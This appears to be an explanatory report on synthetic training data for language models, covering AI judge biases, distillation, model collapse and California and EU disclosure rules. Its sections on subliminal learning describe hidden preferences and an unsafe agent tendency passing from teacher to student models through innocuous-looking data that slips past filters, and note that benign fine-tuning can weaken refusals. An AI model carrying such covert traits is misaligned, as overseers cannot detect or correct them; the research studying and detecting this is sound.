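Some judges favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. Lee and colleagues found this position bias mainly in smaller models, and corrected for it by asking the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaging the probabilities. Suppose a judge gives the correct risotto answer an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 60%, so the label still narrowly favours the correct answer. If the judge always chose the first response, the average would be 50% and the label would carry no information. Randomising the order, as Banerjee and colleagues did, also prevents the bias from consistently favouring one model, but leaves more noise in each label.

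Length and formatting are harder to correct because they belong to the response itself. A test called RM-Bench measures their influence by pairing a correct response with an incorrect one and varying the style. In the easy version the correct response has the more elaborate style, in the normal version the styles match, and in the hard version the incorrect response is the more elaborate. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report these accuracies for reward models, which often learn from AI labels:

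| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.1% | 80.0% | 54.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |

On the hard version, the first model did worse than random guessing. The third model, though much smaller, did far better after training on more carefully checked pairs, so the first model's weakness comes largely from its training data.

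Developers can also reduce the effect of length during training. *Tulu 3* divides each response's term in the DPO loss by its number of tokens, so a long response can't gain an advantage just by accumulating small changes over many tokens. In the paper's tests, this was the only variant of preference training that improved on the starting model. However, it doesn't correct for formatting, and Curci and colleagues still found that fixed pairs performed badly with the same loss.

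Judges may also favour text that resembles their own. In *UltraFeedback*, GPT-4 was both the judge and one of the 17 generators. *UltraFeedback* drew four models for each prompt, so GPT-4 would have scored its own response against three others for about 15,000 prompts. A judge from outside the pool would not grade its own responses, but it may still favour generators that were trained on its output. Liu, Zeng and colleagues instead combined the judgements of several models, which reduces the influence of any one model's preferences but not of preferences they share.

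### Where human labels still help

The usual argument for human labels is that the assistant is supposed to serve people, and a judge model can only estimate what they want. Lee and colleagues also warn that training can amplify a judge model's biases, and they recommend expert annotators for fields such as medicine and law. Defenders of AI feedback reply that human labels are expensive and unreliable. People disagree with each other on about a quarter of summary pairs and contradict their own earlier choices.

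Random and consistent mistakes affect preference data differently. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A, and annotators mark the response they don't prefer a quarter of the time, at random. A still receives 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the labels, and collecting more labels makes its lead more certain. But if an AI judge consistently prefers B because it is longer, collecting more of its labels won't correct the mistake. Unreliable human labels can therefore be more useful than consistent AI labels if the human errors are random, but often they aren't, as the crowdworkers who rewarded evasive answers show.

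Simply adding human labels to AI labels may not help. When Lee and colleagues combined the two, the result was no better than with human labels alone. Liu, Zeng and colleagues used people more selectively. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and improved the labels in repeated rounds:

1. Annotators check a small set of pairs, following detailed guidelines.
2. The researchers train a reward model on labels from language models and test it against the human-checked pairs.
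3. A program looks for unchecked pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
4. Several language models label these pairs, with similar human-checked examples in their prompts.

After eight rounds and about a million pairs, models filtered the remaining data without human help. The final set has 26 million pairs. The best reward model trained on it averaged 85.8 on seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large.

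The researchers tested parts of this process in a single round. Filtering new pairs with language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while human filtering improved it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples added 0.9 points to the gain from using them alone, so a modest number of human labels can improve many AI labels.

A second experiment tested what made the human checks useful. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had model-written notes on what a good response should contain, and to 3.2 when they could also use search engines and AI assistants. Most of the benefit therefore came from giving people the means to investigate, and unaided human judgement was only slightly better than unaided model judgement.

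The guidelines did not let annotators rely entirely on a language model, but for programming questions told them to have one run the code and check the result. Liu, Zeng and colleagues still call this human annotation because a person made the final decision. A developer can therefore describe a preference label as human even if a model wrote both responses, suggested the criteria and checked the facts.

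## What does a model gain and inherit from training on model output?

Whether model output is better training material than human writing depends on which part of an example the model supplies. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that keep the number of examples equal and change only the prompts or only the responses.

### Human-written and model-written data at equal size

For general chat, prompts from real users can still have an advantage over prompts written by a model. In *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025) had open models answer about 454,000 opening requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They compared the result with Magpie data, in which a model also writes the requests, by training Llama 3.1 8B on equal numbers of examples from each. GPT-4 scored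 the trained models' answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short conversations.

| Model that wrote the responses | Examples | Model-written requests | Human-written requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 49,052 | 5.61 | 6.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 200,000 | 5.82 | 6.50 |

The same model wrote both sets of responses in each row, so the requests are the main difference. Selection may explain part of the gap, since the researchers kept only the highest-scoring examples with human requests, about one in nine for the upper row. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, model-written instructions did better than real ones. Their generator started from real requests and Magpie's did not, so the two results may differ because Yu and colleagues had a better way of generating prompts.

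The responses mattered more than the requests. Models that Ma and colleagues trained on the collection's original responses, which various chatbots had written by mid-2023, scored at most 4.15. A model trained on new responses from Llama 3.1 405B to the same pool of requests scored 6.82.

Responses written by people work surprisingly badly as training data for reasoning. Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, asked former mathematics competitors to write out their full thinking on 50 hard problems and had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, solve the same problems. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each set of solutions and tested it on 256 competition problems.

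| Source of the 50 solutions | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, first version | 2,679 | 5.5% |
| People, fourth version | 3,171 | 4.5% |
| People, fourth version edited by a model | 1,367 | 10.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 3,444 | 19.3% |

The volunteers revised their solutions three times, adding phrases such as "But wait" and working through simple cases, but accuracy did not improve. Du and colleagues noticed that people usually write a solution after they have found it, and so put conclusions before the steps that led to them. The model's text follows the search as it happens. The comparison somewhat favoured the model, because the researchers sampled 512 of its attempts at each problem and kept a correct one.

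*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with more examples and smaller student models. It matched human solutions with solutions from Gemma 2 27B, some of which had the right final answer and some a wrong one. The table gives the best accuracy reached during training.

| Student and test | Human solutions | Model solutions, right answer | Model solutions, wrong answer |
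|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, competition mathematics | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| Gemma 2 2B, grade-school mathematics | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, grade-school mathematics | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B, Python programming | 22% | 29% | 26% |

Students trained on even the model's failed solutions did better than those trained on correct human ones. Chandra and colleagues give two reasons. Many failed solutions are mostly sound, with one slip, and model-written text is closer to what the student would write itself. They infer the second from the loss at the start of training on competition mathematics, which was 0.86 for human solutions and 0.57 for the model's correct ones. To test it, they had Gemma 2 27B reword the human solutions without adding anything. Training on the reworded solutions instead of the originals raised accuracy in competition mathematics from 17% to 20% for the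 2-billion-parameter student and from 30% to 37% for a 9-billion-parameter one. The larger student also did better when trained on the reworded solutions than on the generator's own. So at least part of the advantage comes from the wording, and human solutions reworded by a model may be the best training material.

A student model's own output is even closer to how it already writes. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), the target model performed better after training on its own reasoning than on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

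Synthetic data does less well on simpler tasks where people can easily supply the answer. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) compares synthetic and human-labelled examples for training text classifiers in languages with little training data. Up to about 100 examples, they worked equally well. Beyond that, human-labelled examples kept improving the classifier, while additional synthetic ones helped less and less. This may be because the generator wasn't instructed to vary its examples, so later ones added little new information.

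### From copied style to distilled reasoning

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested a belief many developers held that year, that low-cost imitation had nearly closed the gap to ChatGPT. The study trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. On tests of factual knowledge, general knowledge and programming, the trained models were no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Crowdworkers still rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

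The students had learned to write confident, well-organised answers, and raters without specialist knowledge missed the mistakes in them. More imitation data hardly changed the ratings, while a larger base model improved them. Narrow imitation worked much better. After training on about 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia, a student came close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation would need far more data or a better base model.

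Distilled reasoning data has since provided both. DeepSeek trained its own model and several smaller students on a set of about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 29 times the largest amount in the 2023 experiments. Students trained on such data improve on tests with checkable answers, so the gains can't come from style alone.

The 2023 argument still holds in part, because what a student gains from a teacher depends heavily on what the student learned in pre-training. Du and colleagues needed only 20 solutions from QwQ-32B-Preview to raise Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy to 17.1%, above the 11.7% of a much larger mathematics model that had no training in long reasoning. Twenty examples can't convey much mathematics, so the base model must already have had most of the knowledge and learned from the examples a way to use it. The same 20 solutions did not raise the accuracy of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter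 versions above that of the larger mathematics model.

### Mixing synthetic and natural text in pre-training

The advantage of model output is smaller when it makes up all of the pre-training text. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, researchers at Meta and elsewhere trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They used unfiltered web pages, two kinds of rephrased pages and newly generated textbooks, separately and in mixtures, and measured loss on text from a wide range of other sources.

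Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. But a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. The share mattered more for textbooks. A model with 1 billion parameters did better with one third textbooks than with web text alone once it was trained on about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds textbooks stayed worse than web text alone.

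In a finer search, the best share of rephrased text was around 30%. For textbooks, the best share was often below 5% in small training runs and rose with scale. Larger models also tolerated synthetic text less well than smaller ones. The size of the generator had a limited effect. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model produced better material than a 3-billion one, but the 70-billion version was no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes worse.

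To predict larger runs, the researchers fitted the loss after *D* tokens with the formula

*L*(*D*) = *B* / *D*^β + *E*

More data reduces the first term but never brings the loss below *E*. In a version of the formula that also includes model size, nearly every data set containing synthetic text had a lower *E* than web text alone. This suggests that synthetic text can improve the final result as well as speed up training, but *E* is an extrapolation to infinite data and model size. Unfiltered web pages are also a weak baseline, so developers who already filter their web text carefully would probably gain less from rephrasing it.

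Mixtures of web text and synthetic text beat web text alone, even though web text had the widest vocabulary and the word frequencies closest to the tests. The gain therefore doesn't come from synthetic text resembling the test material more. Rephrasing seems to make text clearer but somewhat less varied, and the natural text in a mixture restores some of the variety.

### How repeated training loses information

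Those experiments cover one round of training on model output. Model collapse can happen over many rounds, when each model is trained on the output of the one before.

A normal distribution shows the mechanism. Suppose it has variance σ₀². Draw *M* values from it, estimate the mean and variance from those values, draw *M* new values from the estimated distribution, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. The values always lie a little closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average the estimate is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/*M*. After *n* generations the expected variance is

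E[σₙ²] = (1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ σ₀²

With 100 values per generation, about 61% of the variance is left after 50 generations (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), compared with 99.5% with 10,000 values.

Statisticians often correct this bias by dividing by *M* − 1 instead of *M*. The expected variance then stays at σ₀², but collapse still happens. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and equal percentage gains and losses don't cancel out, so a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75%. With *M* = 100, a typical run keeps about 60% of its variance after 50 generations, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average at 100%. Without the correction, a typical run keeps about 36%.

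Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, considered a Gaussian repeatedly fitted to samples from the previous fit. They proved that with unbiased estimates and a fixed sample size, its variance shrinks to zero with probability 1 and its expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the process as a random walk and shows that increasing the sample size each generation can prevent collapse, but the size has to grow faster if the estimates are biased.

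Rare material disappears first. If a share *q* of texts has some feature, the probability that a sample of *M* texts contains none with that feature is (1 − *q*)^*M*. If one recipe in 1,000 is for barley risotto, a sample of 1,000 recipes has a 37% chance of containing none. When it contains none, a model that reproduces the sample's frequencies will never suggest barley risotto, and neither will any later model trained only on that model's output.

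Real language models add other errors, because a network may be unable to represent the true distribution or fail to find the best fit. Shumailov and colleagues tested the combined effect on OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, trained the next generation on those continuations, and repeated this several times. Later generations predicted the original articles less well. Their output included more and more highly predictable text, along with some strange passages that the first model would almost never have produced. The decline was minor when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round.

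### Does real training resemble model collapse?

In those experiments, new output replaced all or most of the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding new output to everything collected before. They trained series of small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories. When new output replaced the earlier data, the loss on the original kind of story rose from generation to generation. When it was added, the loss stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so the experiment tested whether models preserve their starting data, not whether it matters that people wrote them.

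The mathematics is clearest for linear regression, where each generation fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data and then generates new data from it. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of expected error, so the total grows in proportion to *n*. With accumulation, the data from round *i* make up only about 1/*i* of the total, and their noise adds squared error in proportion to 1/*i*². The sum

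1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds follow. Size alone isn't enough. If each round discards the old data but generates a larger new set to match the accumulated total, the added errors shrink only as 1/*i*, and their sum grows without limit, though slowly.

Pre-training is better described as accumulation than replacement. Human text from earlier years remains available as model-written pages are added to the web, and Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Post-training can be closer to replacement. Ma and colleagues, for example, discarded old chatbot answers and generated new ones. Even then, the student starts from a base model trained largely on human text, and the new answers come from a better model than the old ones.

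Filtering can keep some errors from passing to the next generation of models, but it can't restore an answer like the barley risotto if no model proposes it. Filtering can also reduce variety, since it tends to remove hard prompts.

Researchers still disagree about how far accumulation helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that some theorists think it only delays collapse, while others think avoiding collapse requires a substantial share of real data in every round. Part of the dispute is over definitions, and *Position* (2025) points out that the same experiment can count as collapse under one definition and not under another. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps growing, so a model whose error levels off somewhat higher has not collapsed by their definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses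 networks of models that learn from each other. It finds that a model trained entirely on synthetic data can remain stable if its sources are stable, but collapses if any chain of teachers leads back to an unstable source.

Variety can shrink long before a model becomes useless. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues accumulated generated images of faces, the faces from later models still varied in features such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses. Text can lose variety after a single round of generation. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) compared human and model answers to the same set of about 15,000 prompts. The models' answers were three times as long on average and had a less varied vocabulary.

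Schaffelder and Gatt then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the human answers, on answers from the same model, or on answers from four different models of similar size. They measured how unusual the trained models' responses were by computing their perplexity under the original Llama. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, with 1 meaning perfect prediction.

| Training responses | Perplexity of the trained model's output |
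|---|---|
| None | 1.30 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B alone | 1.26 |
| From four models | 1.38 |
| From people | 2.68 |

Training the model on its own output made it slightly more predictable. Training on answers from several generators moved it a little away from its usual phrasing, and human answers moved it much further. Answers from several generators also made the model better at predicting new human-written answers, while its own output made it worse. For teaching mathematics, however, text that the model being trained already predicted easily worked best. A developer may therefore want model-written solutions for reasoning and more human writing where variety matters.

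### Preferences hidden in numbers

Developers expect a student to inherit some of what is visible in its data. For example, *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found that a teacher prompted with questions that were hard for the student usually wrote new questions that were also hard for the student. Subliminal learning is stranger because the student acquires a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait.

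Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in 2026. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment with open models:

1. A hidden instruction tells a model that it loves a certain animal, such as owls, and thinks about it all the time. This model is the teacher.
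2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, up to ten at a time.
3. A program removes any response that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers train a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining responses, without the hidden instruction.
5. They ask this student for its favourite animal.

A control student learns from numbers that the model wrote without the instruction. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the general result for Qwen2.5-7B, finding that students often named the teacher's animal more than the control did. The effect was not reliable for every animal, and students whose teacher was told to love elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name that animal.

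The effects were larger for politicians. When the teacher's instruction expressed love for Donald Trump, the student named him in 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. The original Qwen model refused to name a favourite politician in 20% to 25% of cases, and the students refused less often. Training on chess moves also passed on preferences, though more weakly than training on numbers. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 4B than in Qwen, and almost absent in the European model Ministral 8B.

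Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-preferring teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also found that single digits carried preferences better than three-digit numbers, although they had expected the smaller range to weaken the effect by leaving less room for a signal.

More data can strengthen the signal. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that a measure of the trait in the student rose from 2.0 with 10,000 examples to 8.5 with 60,000. The researchers then excluded from the loss the first token in each example where the teacher's choice differed from the untrained student's. Excluding these tokens, which made up under 6% of the total, weakened the effect, but the measure still reached 7.1 with 60,000 examples,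 so a large part of the signal must lie elsewhere in the text.

### Why the starting model matters

A short calculation shows how unrelated data can carry a trait. Suppose student and teacher start with the same parameters, and a small change *δ* gives the teacher its trait. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately *Jδ*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each parameter. One small training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's parameters by *ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*, where *η* is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

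*δ* · (*ηJ*ᵀ*Jδ*) = *η*‖*Jδ*‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, even if the input is a list of numbers. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem of this kind for models that start with the same parameters. If the starting parameters differ, the models' outputs differ for many reasons besides *δ*, and the guarantee no longer holds.

The experiments fit this fairly well. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports much weaker transfer between different models than between copies of the same one. But the theorem covers only the direction of a small step. It doesn't establish how far the student will move over a whole training run, or whether that will be far enough to change its favourite animal.

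*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect depends on training with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. This method leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a pair of small matrices for each large one, adding the pair's product to it. The rank of the small matrices limits how complex the change can be. Transfer was usually strongest at a middle rank, which differed between animals, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters.

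The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. The table shows the share of answers that mentioned a wolf after LoRA training at rank 8 on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. Before this training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers.

| System prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested with no prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
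|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The student was a Qwen model in every case. Just telling it during training and testing that it was ChatGPT made the preference almost universal, but the preference disappeared when the same student was tested as Qwen.

Van der Weijden and colleagues also used LoRA at rank 8, so their replication doesn't rule out this objection. Cloud and colleagues' results with GPT-4.1 don't either, because OpenAI does not disclose how its service trains customers' models. The effect is real in these experiments, but it is uncertain how often it occurs in ordinary training of all parameters on varied data.

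### Errors, habits and test questions

Other kinds of inheritance need no hidden signal. Chandra and colleagues had a model write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false intermediate results, and mixed them with solutions that reached the right answer. The accuracy of Gemma 2 2B fell steadily as their share grew:

| Share of flawed solutions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
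| Accuracy | 23% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 8% |

A student model can therefore tolerate solutions with a single mistake, but not reasoning that is wrong throughout. Checking the final answer would not catch all such reasoning. Chandra and colleagues examined ten Gemma 2 27B solutions with correct answers and found that four were fundamentally flawed.

Distillation can also leave a student more reliant than its teacher on misleading clues, such as a word that often appears with one answer in the training data without being a reason for it. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found this in some cases, and using a larger teacher did not solve the problem. When the teacher had been trained to rely less on such clues, the benefit carried over to the student best if the two models were similar in size.

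Schaffelder and Gatt found that training on either human or synthetic answers could weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, even though the training data were harmless. Models trained on synthetic answers tended to give higher-quality, and so potentially more dangerous, answers to such requests. Training also reduced models' preference for their own writing when judging text, most with human data and least with output from a single model.

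Evidence on political bias is more limited. The experiments with politicians show that a student can pick up a strong preference from a teacher, but the teacher's preference came from a hidden instruction. They do not show how much of a commercial model's ordinary political lean passes to students trained on its answers.

Test questions can also pass from generator to student. Suppose a generator's pre-training data included the risotto question and its answer, and the same question appears in a public test. If asked for cooking problems, the generator may produce one about 300 g of rice for four people, with the names and setting changed. The student's developer could search the new data for the test's exact wording and find nothing. The student's score would then partly reflect training on a reworded test question, even though its developer never collected any test questions.

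Models can reproduce enough of their training data that passing test questions on to models trained on their output is a practical concern. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) trained Olmo 2 7B on examples extracted from an already trained model. The extracted set had as many examples as the original instruction-tuning set but a third fewer tokens, and the model trained on it performed about as well on most tests as one trained on the original. If the original set had contained test questions, some of them could have been extracted too.

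Developers can also shape data around a test without copying it. Gudibande and colleagues developed 6,000 factual questions from ten examples in the validation set of the benchmark they later used to measure success. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) directly studies the transfer of benchmark knowledge in Qwen and Gemma models of several sizes, but ran most of its experiments only once. It is still unclear how much such leakage inflates published scores.

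### Why the text alone may not be enough

Inspecting examples one at a time works for finding wrong sums and copied test questions, but it works less well when the signal lies in the dataset as a whole. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes student models trained on the recorded actions of teachers with an unsafe tendency. The students acquired the tendency even though a filter had removed visible traces of it from the recordings.

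The teachers' plans were recognisably short, averaging 9 to 14 words against about 65 for the original model. This style could not have carried the trait, because harmless teachers wrote the same way and their students stayed close to normal in longer conversations. The unsafe teacher may have failed the filter more often on certain prompts. The remaining examples would then all be harmless, but the pattern of missing ones would still carry information. The researchers could not confirm this or find any other way the trait was passed on.

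A hidden bias in model-written data is easier to identify when investigators know which model, called the teacher, wrote the data. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtract the values for clean responses, and compare the remainder with a list of possible topics. Their method scored 0.83 at identifying the hidden topic when they knew the teacher and 0.46 when they didn't, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Different teachers apparently expressed the same bias in different words. The method in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) needs no prior idea of the trait, but it assumes the teacher expresses the trait consistently across tasks, and the researchers tested it on only one model.

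Knowing which model generated a data set is therefore useful, even when every example looks harmless, but the model's name alone may not be enough. In the experiments with numbers, the teacher instructed to love owls and the control were the same model. They differed only in that instruction, which did not appear in the data.

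## What does the law require developers to disclose about synthetic data?

California and the European Union both require developers to publish a summary of their training data that covers synthetic data. Under California's rules, developers must say whether they generated any, and under the EU's they must also say which models generated it. Neither requires them to disclose what share of the training data is synthetic.

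### California's twelve items

California's Assembly Bill 2013, codified in *Civil Code section 3111*, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that are publicly available to Californians, whether free or paid. The developer must post documentation on its website before each release or substantial modification. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok and is challenging the law, complains in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the law counts anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" an AI system as a developer. A company that fine-tunes another company's open model may therefore have to post documentation too.

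The documentation must include a high-level summary of the datasets that covers at least twelve items. The law does not specify how most of these items apply to synthetic data, so the second column below is an interpretation.

| Item | Applied to a model-written data set |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | Could reveal the generator, if the developer treats it as the source |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | A general statement, such as "teaches the model to follow instructions" |
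| 3. Number of data points, in ranges if preferred | Its size, though perhaps only within a total |
| 4. Types of labels, or general characteristics of unlabelled data | That labels record preferences, but not who or what gave them |
| 5. Any material under copyright, trademark or patent | Could include rephrased copyrighted pages |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Yes, if a vendor sold the set |
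| 7. Any personal information | Possible, for example in prompts from real users |
| 8. Any aggregate consumer information | Rarely relevant |
| 9. Any cleaning or modification, and why | Filtering of the generated examples |
| 10. Period of collection | The dates of generation, if generating counts as collecting |
| 11. Dates of first use | The date training on the set began |
| 12. Whether the system used or continuously uses synthetic data generation | Yes or no |

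Under item 12, a developer "may" explain why it needed synthetic data, but item 2 requires it to describe how its datasets further the system's purpose. A cautious developer would cover a synthetic dataset under all twelve items, like any other dataset, though a less forthcoming one could describe all its datasets together in a few sentences and answer item 12 with "yes". No item expressly requires a developer to name the generator, identify the stage of training or state what share of the data is synthetic.

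The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is either security and integrity or operating aircraft in US airspace. It also exempts systems developed for national security or defence that only federal bodies can use. It has no exemption for small developers, open models or trade secrets.

Section 3111 sets no fine and names no enforcement agency. It would likely be enforced through California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets the attorney general sue over business practices that break another law. According to Mondaq's *When courts become the regulator*, Attorney General Rob Bonta has started an AI accountability programme.

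### xAI's challenge in court

xAI sued Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect, and posted a short disclosure the next day. In January it asked a federal court to block enforcement against it while the case continued. xAI made three constitutional arguments:

- The sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets. Forcing it to publish them takes its property without compensation.
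- The law compels speech by making xAI publish facts that it would rather keep private.
- The law is too vague, because it doesn't define "dataset" and a company can't tell whether a summary should have 100 words or 100 pages.

Synthetic data is only a small part of this argument. The motion cites item 12 as one of several provisions that would expose trade secrets if they required more than a "yes" or "no". That citation may be a mistake, since the accompanying sentence describes data cleaning, which is item 9.

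Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract, because the company had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. He let the case continue, partly because the state had declined to rule out enforcing the law against xAI.

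The free-speech argument came closer to succeeding. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) includes long extracts from the order. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products, for example by telling them whether a model was trained on certain medical data. Under the test he applied, California must show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, since further evidence might show that the summaries are of limited use to consumers, but he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win.

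Bernal also rejected the vagueness claim for now, finding the list of items specific enough. He left open whether the law covers only data used in training or all data used in development. This could matter if a developer generates a synthetic data set, tries it in a small experiment and leaves it out of the final training run. Item 12 refers to the system's "development", so answering "yes" seems safer for that developer.

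xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The legal news service MLex, in *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), summarises its opening brief from May, which argues that "consumer curiosity" can't justify the law. California replied in July that the required facts are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Much depends on which test the judges apply. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supports California, asks for a more lenient one that courts use for factual, uncontroversial disclosures.

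The court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law remains in force in the meantime. The appeal concerns only the refusal to block it temporarily, so the decision may not settle whether the law is constitutional.

### The EU summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers of open-source models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used for training. The summary must follow the template that the European Commission issued in July 2025, and it covers all stages of training, from pre-training to fine-tuning and alignment. Providers can leave out documents that a model only retrieves while answering, unless the model also learns from them.

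Section 2.5 of the template, on synthetic data, has four required fields:

1. Whether the provider created AI-generated data to train the model, or had someone else create it.
2. Whether the data are text, images, video, audio or something else.
3. The names of any general-purpose models on the market that generated the data, with links to their own summaries where available.
4. Information about any other AI models that generated the data, including the provider's own unreleased models.

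The fourth field includes a general description of the generator's training data, "if known" to the provider and if people need it to exercise their legal rights. The European Commission wants to prevent providers from using synthetic data to avoid the rest of the form. A provider could, for example, train an unreleased model on a newspaper archive, have it write a million articles and train the public model only on those. Without the fourth field, the public model's summary could omit the archive. The summary may still omit it if the unreleased generator belongs to another company that keeps its training data secret, because the provider only has to describe what it knows.

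Providers do not have to disclose the amount of synthetic data or its share of the total. They report only the overall size of the training data for each type of content. For text, the choices are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. K2-Horizon's pre-training corpus, nearly half of it synthetic, would fall in the top range even without its synthetic tokens.

The duty applies to models that reach the market on or after 2 August 2025. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If they can't recover some of the information, or could do so only with disproportionate effort, they must state and justify the gap. A developer that names an older model as the source of its synthetic data in Section 2.5 may therefore have no summary to link to until 2027.

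The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market.

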